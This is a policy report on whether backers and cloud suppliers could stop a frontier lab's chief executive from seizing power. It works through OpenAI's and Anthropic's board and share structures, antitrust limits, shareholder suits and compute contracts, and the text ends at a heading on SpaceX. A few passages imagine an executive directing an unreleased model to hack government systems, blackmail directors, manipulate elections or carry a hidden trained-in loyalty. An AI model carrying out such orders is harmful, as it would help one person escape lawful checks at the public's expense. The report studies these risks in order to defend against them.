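# Can investors and cloud partners restrain the leaders of frontier AI companies?

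## Who pays for frontier AI, and what restraining an executive would require

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence models of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both began as independent start-ups and run largely on other companies' money and computing power. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia sell them computing power or chips, and each owns shares in one or both of them. SoftBank (a Japanese technology investor), venture capital firms and the investment funds of several governments have invested cash. In this report, a backer is any outside party that supplies a lab with equity, debt or computing power.

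This dependence matters for governance because a chief executive in command of very capable AI might try to gain power that nobody else can check. A company that supplies the chips or the money might be able to restrain that executive by withholding them, but it would have to be both able and willing to refuse.

### Why the labs need outsiders

A lab trains a frontier model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and needs more chips to serve the finished model to customers. The chips, the data centres that house them and the power that runs them are together called compute. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced $110 billion in new investment, lists "compute, distribution, and capital" as three requirements for meeting demand.

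Compute is scarce as well as expensive. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in early 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at a yearly rate of 80 times, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Customers ran into usage limits. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, the company then rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It did so even though SpaceX owns a competing lab and its head, Elon Musk, had publicly attacked Anthropic three months earlier. A lab that is short of capacity this month cannot build more in time, so it rents from whoever has spare machines.

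The labs commit to buying this capacity long before they have the income to pay for it. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that put OpenAI's chip and data centre commitments above $665 billion and its annualised revenue at about $50 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) counts roughly $900 billion of commitments for Anthropic, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some of the largest commitments are take-or-pay, meaning the lab must pay a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity.

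Anthropic needs cash less urgently than it did. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock market listing in November 2026 and the private share sale alongside it. Before those sales, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing. OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and was still raising private money in November. A threat to withhold new funding therefore probably puts more pressure on OpenAI at present, while losing access to chips would hurt both labs immediately.

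Backers also help the labs reach customers. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to the company's final prospectus (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*).

### Boards, directors and chief executives

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive runs the company from day to day and often sits on the board too. For example, Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned that day as president, chief executive and director, and that its board had appointed the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and begun searching for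 a permanent one.

A backer who wants a chief executive gone therefore has to persuade the directors or replace them. That is harder than usual at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are public benefit corporations, US for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. At Anthropic, a majority of the board answers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect and can remove those directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a single founders' share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which carry a claim on profits but no vote on general company matters.

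### The main backers

The table below lists the labs' backers as of early December 2026. SoftBank's figures come from its November results, as reported in Chinese by 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is the figure Fortune gave when OpenAI restructured in October 2025; later share sales will have diluted that stake unless Microsoft bought enough new stock to maintain it. The names of Anthropic's smaller backers and the sums they promised come from Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026).

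The percentages for Amazon and Nvidia in OpenAI, and for AMD and Broadcom in Anthropic, are calculated from the price of the share sales they joined. For example, new investors put $122 billion into OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion beforehand. That brought its value to $852 billion, so $50 billion would buy just under 6% of it. A dash means the named sources give no figure.

| Lab | Backer | Stake | Money | Supplier or rival | Source |
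|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 27% in October 2025 | At least four funding rounds; stake then worth about $135 billion | Cloud supplier and rival | Fortune; Deutscher |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% | $64.6 billion | Mainly a financial investor | 每经网 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 6% if paid in full | $50 billion announced | Cloud supplier and rival | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 3.5% if paid in full | $30 billion announced | Chip supplier | OpenAI |
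| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting | About $18 billion | Cloud and chip supplier, reseller and rival | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4%, non-voting | About $33 billion | Cloud and chip supplier, reseller and rival | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | — | $5 billion committed in 2025, plus shares bought in November 2026 | Cloud supplier, reseller and rival | Nolan; Zinner |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | — | $10 billion committed in 2025, plus shares bought in November 2026 | Chip supplier | Nolan; Zinner |
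| Anthropic | AMD | About 0.2%, non-voting | $2.5 billion | Chip supplier | Zinner |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | Under 0.1%, non-voting | About $1 billion | Equipment supplier and lender | Zinner |
| Anthropic | Venture firms; state funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi | — | — | Financial investors | Nolan |
| SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | Owner, by acquisition | — | Rival to both labs; supplies compute to Anthropic | Axios |

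Backers often release promised funding in tranches, installments that the lab receives only when it meets stated conditions. Of the $40 billion that Google pledged to Anthropic in April 2026, $30 billion depended on milestones. Backers' stakes can also grow, as Amazon's share of Anthropic would if it converted all the notes it holds, which would bring it to 23.6%.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in several competing companies, and here the investors are also suppliers and, in two cases, competitors. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees the holdings as hedges, because a technology company whose own models fall behind still owns part of a lab whose models did not. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our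 investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Broadcom supplies computing equipment, owns shares, and stands ready to lend Anthropic money to rent chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the notes for this lending among the exhibits to the filing.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab sit inside Alphabet and Meta, whose founders hold most of the votes through supervoting shares, which carry votes far out of proportion to their economic value. No outside cloud partner has power over either lab. SpaceX's AI business also gets its money through a parent company, and outside investors buy shares in the whole rocket, satellite and AI group rather than in the lab.

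### What an executive might do

People who worry about the power of AI executives often have different kinds of conduct in mind, and backers have reason to treat each differently.

An executive may race for market share by releasing models sooner than the safety staff would like, cutting prices, or ordering chips years before the revenue exists to pay for them. This may be reckless, but rivals can respond, regulators and courts can step in, and shareholders will often be pleased.

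An executive may instead remove internal checks by filling the board with allies, weakening the trust or foundation that appoints directors, dismissing the employees most likely to object, or hiding from the board what the newest model can do. Much of this can be lawful. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the founders, acting with the employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If they did so openly and for stated reasons, it would not be a seizure of power, but fewer people could say no the next time.

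An executive might also use AI to take power illegitimately, meaning to gain control over other people or institutions that no lawful process has granted. The executive might direct the lab's models to break into government systems, blackmail officials, or manipulate an election, or might train a hidden loyalty into models that an army or ministry later uses. Internal deployment, a lab's use of its own models, matters here because it includes unreleased models, which people at the lab could misuse before anyone outside has access to them.

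A bid for dominance is an executive's attempt to gain power that rivals, the board, the law or the state can no longer check. This includes taking power illegitimately but excludes ordinary competition for customers, however fierce. Removing internal checks is harder to classify, because the same charter change could be routine or could be preparation for such a bid, and outsiders may only learn which it was from what the executive does afterwards.

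Restraint here means stopping or reversing such a bid. A cloud company that wins a better price from a lab, or gets a product delayed, has influence over the business, but this does not show that it could stop an executive who no longer cared about the business relationship.

### Four conditions for restraint

A lever is a right or a practical ability that lets a backer impose a cost on a lab or its executives. Examples are a vote, a contract the backer can suspend, or a payment it can hold back. Owning a lever is only part of what restraint takes. Four conditions have to hold together:

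1. The backer must see the bid, early enough and clearly enough to tell it from normal business.
2. The backer must want to stop it, even at a cost to its own shares and sales.
3. The backer must have a lever that works on this executive and this plan, which a cost to the company in general may fail to do.
4. The backer must act in time, before the executive no longer needs what the backer supplies.

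Suppose a lab's directors plan to vote on Friday on whether to dismiss the chief executive. On Monday the chief executive has an unreleased model read the directors' private messages and draft threats against them. The model runs in the data centre of a cloud company that owns a tenth of the lab, but the company's meters show only that the chips are busy, as they usually are. On Wednesday an engineer at the lab tips off the cloud company. Its managers must weigh an accusation they cannot verify against a stake worth perhaps a hundred billion dollars and years of rent from the lab. They can switch off the chips, which would stop the model if the lab keeps no copy with another supplier. But their lawyers don't finish reading the contract until the following Tuesday, after the frightened directors have voted to keep the chief executive.

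Restraint requires all four conditions to hold at once, so middling odds on each produce poor odds overall. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The 70% is only illustrative, and the conditions are surely not independent. For example, a backer with a close relationship to a lab may see more of what goes on there but also have more to lose by acting. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to each supplier equals about 4% of revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent, and 63% for SpaceX. On those figures, Alphabet could cut off Anthropic and absorb the lost revenue, though it would still put its Anthropic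 shares at risk, while SpaceX would lose a large part of its income.

Having several backers helps if any one of them could stop a bid alone, because each additional backer is another chance that somebody notices and objects. But if the lab can move its work from one supplier to another, the suppliers have to act together, and a single one that prefers to keep the business is enough to undo the others' efforts.

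## Votes and board seats

Shareholders who want to remove a chief executive have to do it through the board. Delaware law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in an ordinary Delaware company a contested removal would go like this:

1. Unhappy shareholders nominate their own candidates for the board, or call a vote to remove sitting directors. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason.
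2. Shareholders vote. In a contested election, the candidates with the most votes take the seats.
3. Once the new directors have a majority on the board, they dismiss the chief executive and appoint a successor.
4. The successor takes over the authority to sign contracts, direct staff and control the company's accounts and computer systems.

Often the first two steps never happen, because directors who expect to lose a vote act before it takes place.

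An investor with 28% of the shares would be powerful in such a company. If shareholders cast 80% of the possible votes, a side with over 40% of all shares wins a two-way contest, so the investor would need allies with only about 12% more. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but they cannot take the first two steps.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's prospectus of November 2026 divides the company's stock into five classes, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

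| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders, employees | Yes | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Amazon, Google, other suppliers, Anthropic's own charitable fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
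| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |

Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% of Anthropic are all Class N shares, which do not count in a general shareholder vote. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote and all the Class A shares divide the other 49.9%, so the founders would win even if every public investor opposed them. Their actual margin would be wider, because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Selling more stock to the public would not change the result, because new Class A shares do not dilute the founders' percentage (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

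Amazon cannot get votes by exchanging its shares. Class N stock becomes Class A only when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets part of the same 49.9%. The suppliers seem to have put little value on voting. Seven of them paid $26 billion for about 313 million Class N shares in the private sale alongside the listing, as Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the final prospectus (*Anthropic, Adding it Up*, 2026). They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for shares with a vote.

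The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, although Zinner notes that one of those appointments needs an additional approval. Dismissing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would take a majority of the board, so the trust's four directors could do it alone if they agreed. They could not remove him from the board, because his seat depends on the general vote, which the founders control.

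Investors had slightly more say before the listing. The holders of voting preferred shares, the class that private investors typically buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the board as of early October as Razavi, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and three directors elected by the trust, whose fourth seat had been vacant since May. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal. On other questions, such as whether to release a model, the vacancy could have left the trust's directors without a majority.

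### If the founders disagree or leave

The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes split in proportion to the public's votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a board candidate and 40% oppose, the founders' 50.1% also splits 60 to 40, and the candidate wins by that margin.

Public shareholders therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked. This might well happen if one founder tried to gain dominance and the others could not agree on what was happening. Even then, the public would choose at most three of the seven directors. Amazon and Google would still have no vote, though anyone who had already bought their shares would.

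The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days, which could be decades away. The Class A holders would then control the whole general vote. However, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election in any year. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove a director from such a board early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust would keep its four seats throughout.

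Giving away stock does not weaken the founders' control either. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote. Rijo found in the exhibits to the October filing that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. A founder who has donated most of their fortune has less reason to chase profit, but also less to lose if a backer's protest lowers the share price.

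### Who chooses the trustees

A majority of the existing trustees appoints new ones, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit. In October the trust had four members and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other members are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement.

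No backer has a say in appointing the trustees, though the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee that receives notice of new trustees. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust's hold on the board makes it a "controlled company".

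Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions. Popular AI cites a passage in the October filing that says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust acts through the directors it appoints. The trust must receive advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to another party, and its directors can then vote against them. That only helps if the step requires notice or reaches the board. Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

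It is also unclear how durable the trust is. Loops found no clause in the pre-listing charter that let shareholders override the trust, and thought any way of dissolving it must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published by early October. The charter changed with the listing. Mowshowitz later read the new filing, which also created the employees' Class E votes, as letting founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. A backer counting on the trustees to stop an executive would have to consider whether that executive could win over the staff.

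If Amazon had evidence that Anthropic's leaders were planning something illegitimate, it could take the evidence to the trustees and the four directors they elect. Anyone else with the same evidence could do the same. Amazon's executives would probably get a faster hearing, but they could not force a decision.

### Amazon's 12% cap

Rijo also reported from the October exhibits that Amazon caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, but the final prospectus puts the stake at 14.6%. The simplest explanation is that the two percentages use different totals. The 14.6% is based only on existing stock, which excludes employees' unexercised options and the notes Amazon has not yet converted into shares. Adding those to the total would make Amazon's present holding a smaller percentage. This is an inference, and the cap might instead apply only to voting stock, or the two companies might have changed it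 before the listing.

Amazon seems to be limiting its holding on purpose. It can turn its older notes into shares at a price of roughly $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on whether the notes date from 2023 or 2024, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At a market price above $83, each conversion brings a large profit on paper, but Amazon converted only part of the notes. Google accepted similar limits. Court filings made public in 2025 showed that Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic and had no votes, board seat or right to send an observer.

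The exact size of Amazon's stake makes little difference to its power of restraint, because it would cast no general votes at 12%, at 14.6%, or at the roughly 24% it would own after converting everything.

### OpenAI's board and Microsoft's stake

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirmed that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's own directors choose their successors, as the boards of many US charities do.

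Removing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would therefore depend on the company's directors or, if they refused, on the foundation's directors, who could replace them. The two boards have largely the same members. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that because of this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two of the foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer.

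Kolter's committee can order OpenAI to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's power is considerable, but it belongs to the foundation rather than to investors.

Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% gives it a share in OpenAI's value but no right to appoint or remove directors. SoftBank, with about 13%, has no such right either, and the two would not gain one by combining their stakes into some 40% of the equity. OpenAI would still find Microsoft's objections more embarrassing to ignore than those of any other outside investor. Microsoft also has contracts with OpenAI for computing power and technology, which could matter much more in a dispute than its shares.

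OpenAI and Anthropic thus block investors at the same point, but differ in who can still act. At Anthropic, trustees with no money in the company and no seats on its board chose four of the seven directors. At OpenAI, the body that supervises the directors consists mostly of the directors themselves. An outsider who wants the chief executive dismissed can therefore appeal to a second group of people at Anthropic, but to hardly anyone besides the directors at OpenAI.

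### Founders who hold the votes themselves

Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX through a special class of stock, as Benzinga notes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes. The first two steps of the removal process exist in such companies, but a chief executive with a majority of the votes controls their outcome. Directors who dismissed Zuckerberg could expect him to vote them out and have a new board reappoint him. Anthropic spreads the equivalent power over seven people who, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, own roughly equal stakes. Amodei needs the support of at least three of the others to win a general vote.

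### Why backers turn down control

Competition law is much of the reason companies invest tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic and accept no vote. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models, so taking control of either company would amount to a merger between rivals, which regulators could block.

Several legal tests apply as a backer's power grows. US companies must notify the antitrust agencies before they buy a large block of voting shares, but shares that carry no vote for directors are generally exempt. A separate US rule bars a person, or a company through its representatives, from sitting on the boards of two competitors. UK merger law applies at a lower level of power, when a company gains "material influence" over another, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy. It applies again if that influence later grows into control.

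Microsoft's experience at OpenAI shows how regulators' attention can make even a non-voting board seat unattractive. After the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, Microsoft obtained an observer's seat, which let it attend meetings and read the papers but not vote. Competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States were looking into the partnership when Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. Microsoft said the new board had made enough progress that the seat was no longer necessary. Apple had been expected to take a similar seat, according to press reports, but did not. OpenAI announced that it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors, where they would see what the company chose to present rather than what its directors see.

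The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished its inquiry in March 2025, after more than a year. It concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control over its commercial policy, so there was no merger to review. It considered that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for compute. The conclusion fits the distinction between influence and restraint fairly well, since Microsoft had supplied most of OpenAI's money and nearly all its computing power, yet a regulator with access to internal documents did not find that it controlled the company. But the finding concerned commercial policy, and the authority had no reason to ask whether Microsoft could stop an executive who had begun to break the law.

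Google faced a more direct threat in November 2024, when the US Department of Justice, in its case about Google's search monopoly, asked a court to make the company sell its investments in AI companies. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, but the threat gave Google good reason to keep its stake in Anthropic passive.

Accounting rules give backers another reason not to seek control. A company that controls another must normally combine the other's results with its own. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94.3 billion came from the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Few finance directors would want to explain such losses to their own shareholders. The labs have also had little reason to offer control, because so many investors have been willing to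 buy without it.

Competition law discourages the most powerful backers from acquiring the votes they would need to restrain a lab's leaders. This is a real drawback if the danger comes from the lab's chief executive. But a technology company that controlled both its own AI business and a leading lab would also concentrate power, and its own executives might need restraining.

### What the law leaves to shareholders

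Investors who give up ordinary votes still have some rights. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own 2% of the stock or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, and Class N stock counts toward the minimum. Amazon and Google own many thousands of times that amount. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which is $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November. Microsoft and SoftBank each own well over 2%, but a typical venture firm would have to sue jointly with other shareholders.

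Winning a lawsuit against directors is much harder than qualifying to bring one. Directors satisfy their duty if they make an informed decision, have no personal interest in it, and do not choose something that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Courts will seldom overrule a board that took advice and kept minutes. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors may also consider only the company's mission when dealing with safety and security, so an investor could hardly sue because a safety delay had cost it money. An investor who believed that the directors were ignoring a danger would have a better argument.

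Delaware law also gives holders of non-voting shares a vote, as a class, on charter changes that would worsen that class's powers, preferences or special rights. If Anthropic tried to reduce Class N's claim on profits while leaving Class A's alone, Amazon and Google could probably block it. But in 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the rule covers only rights that belong specifically to the class. It ruled against holders of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap who had demanded a separate vote on a change shielding company officers from some lawsuits. A charter change that weakened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a check on the founders, would probably leave Class N's rights unchanged, so its holders would have no veto.

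Shareholders can also bring the suits available in any Delaware company, for example against directors who knowingly let it break the law or founders who use their control to enrich themselves. These suits are the most promising route against an outright bid for dominance, because breaking into government systems or blackmailing officials would be illegal whatever the charter allowed. But a court may act too slowly. When Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the Delaware court treated the case as urgent and scheduled the trial for October. A plan that depends on an unreleased model might take only days to carry out. Lawyers can ask for a temporary order much sooner than a trial, but they need evidence, and an investor who doesn't attend board meetings may have none.

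Finally, shareholders can sell their stock if their sale agreements permit it. A large sale by Amazon would be a public sign of distrust and might unsettle employees who own stock. But it would also end Amazon's legal standing as a shareholder, and the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote.

### Does founder control make a lab safer?

Anthropic's founders defend their voting power as protection for the company's mission. In the letter accompanying the prospectus, they say they may move more slowly when safety requires it, even if this weakens the company's competitive position. They give the example of a model they initially held back from wide release because it was too capable of carrying out cyberattacks. They also promise to keep advertising out of Claude. If ordinary shareholders elected the board, an investor who had bought shares at $83 and wanted faster growth could campaign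 against directors who made such decisions.

This argument has force. Shareholders mostly press companies for higher returns, and a lab that delays a model gives up revenue that its competitors may collect. Founders who keep voting control also do not seem to suffer for it in the stock market. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures do not prove that founder control improves results, since stronger companies may find it easier to impose such terms, but they help explain why investors rarely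 refuse to buy.

Vonk, a Dutch blogger who uses Claude daily, replies that the same design deliberately removes shareholder oversight, leaving seven founders and five trustees to decide, with governments as the only outside check. Voting rules in a charter can't depend on investors' motives, so the votes that stop a hedge fund from forcing an early release would also stop Amazon and Google from removing a founder who had started to misuse the company's models.

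How much this loss matters depends on how likely shareholders were to use their votes for that purpose. Investors seldom organise against a chief executive while the share price is rising, and a contested election takes months to prepare. An ordinary vote would probably do little against a fast, secret bid for dominance. It would be more useful against the slow removal of internal checks, because shareholders could see and oppose a proposed charter change or a new slate of directors before the damage was complete. However, Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on those questions, and OpenAI's foundation chooses the company's directors.

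The trust is Anthropic's main answer to this problem, since its members own no shares and can replace a majority of the board. Investors' lack of votes may matter little if the members are independent and well informed, but if they defer to the founders, Amazon and Google have no power to replace the trust's members.

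## Compute contracts

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, but Amazon also owns many of the machines that run Claude. Switching them off would hurt Anthropic sooner than any shareholder campaign would. Amazon's right to do this depends on its contract with Anthropic, and the harm to its own business would depend on how quickly each company could replace the other.

### From reservation to payment

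In a large compute contract, the lab usually promises to rent a certain amount of capacity that does not exist yet, and the supplier uses that promise to borrow money, order chips and secure a site with electricity. Before signing, a supplier can hurt a lab by turning it away or by keeping scarce chips for its own models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". The lab can take its business elsewhere, and sometimes it can limit whom the supplier serves. One of OpenAI's chip suppliers has told investors that its contract with OpenAI restricts it from selling certain products to named competitors.

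After signing a contract, a supplier may deliver late for reasons unrelated to the lab. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments either falls under termination rights or depends on conditions such as the supplier securing money, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. A supplier could therefore put pressure on a lab's management by delivering slowly and blaming construction delays, and the lab would struggle to prove otherwise. But this only affects future capacity, so it might hold back next year's model without stopping an executive from misusing the current one.

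Payment begins as the supplier delivers capacity. The table gives the main terms of Anthropic's contracts with its four largest cloud suppliers, based on its November filings. Microsoft's minimum comes from Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the final prospectus; two weeks earlier it was $44.9 billion. Google's minimum is up from about $114.5 billion in the October filing.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
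|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; also for any tranche of capacity it does not deliver |
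| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

The first three are take-or-pay commitments totaling $278.5 billion, although Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that some adjustments and exceptions apply to Google's and Amazon's. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Google's minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year over its contract and Amazon's averages $11.0 billion.

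These minimums make it expensive for Anthropic to leave a supplier, but they do not give the supplier a right to stop serving Anthropic. They may even weaken the supplier's leverage. A supplier that has agreed to provide capacity for ten years cannot lawfully withdraw it because it no longer trusts the chief executive, unless the contract allows that.

Anthropic is still exposed if a supplier stops providing compute. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If Amazon stopped providing compute, some of those customers would move to a competitor within days, and Anthropic would still owe minimum payments to Google and Microsoft.

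### When a supplier may switch a lab off

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its October filing, including a chip lease and its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Rijo's list of the exhibits does not include the cloud supply contracts, and Anthropic blacked out many commercial terms in the published agreements. The terms on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft could suspend or end its service therefore do not appear to be public. Even less is known about OpenAI, which has not filed to list its shares. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of compute contracts for OpenAI and finds no disclosed cancellation terms for most of that sum.

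Cloud companies' standard terms give some idea of what the private contracts may contain. Amazon's terms let it suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if the customer's use threatens security, could expose Amazon to liability or is fraudulent. Google's give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before Google may suspend the service. Both companies forbid customers to use their machines to break into other people's systems. An executive who directed a model to attack a government network would probably breach that rule, so it may be the most useful existing ground for suspension. However, a customer that has promised $110 billion can bargain for narrower grounds and more time to fix a problem.

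Amazon has shown that it can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, it gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its hosting, saying Parler had failed to remove violent threats. Parler sued, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. The site was offline for about five weeks, until it found another host.

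Microsoft acted more slowly in 2025. On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, in which it said it relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's services, but by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

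Neither customer brought in enough money to matter much to its supplier. In both cases, outsiders could see the problem or journalists had already exposed it. If a lab executive misused an unreleased model inside the company, a cloud provider would see far less evidence, and it would risk tens of billions of dollars in rent by acting.

A supplier can also shut off service first and argue about its rights later. Standard cloud contracts usually cap damages at about a year's fees. If Amazon's contract with Anthropic has a similar cap, Amazon might owe around $11 billion in damages for a mistaken shutdown, which it could afford. But courts do not always apply such caps to a deliberate breach. Amazon would also lose future fees from Anthropic and the trust of other cloud customers.

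Even a fast shutdown might not stop a chief executive's private project. A single copy of a large model probably runs on fewer than a hundred chips, and Anthropic rented more than 220,000 in its first deal with SpaceX alone. If a supplier of 40% of a lab's capacity suspended service, the chief executive would still decide how to use the other 60%, and could turn away paying customers before giving up a few thousand chips for the project. The company would suffer badly while the project continued. Cutting compute would stop the project only if almost every supplier acted, or if one found out which machines the executive was using.

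### The SpaceX agreements

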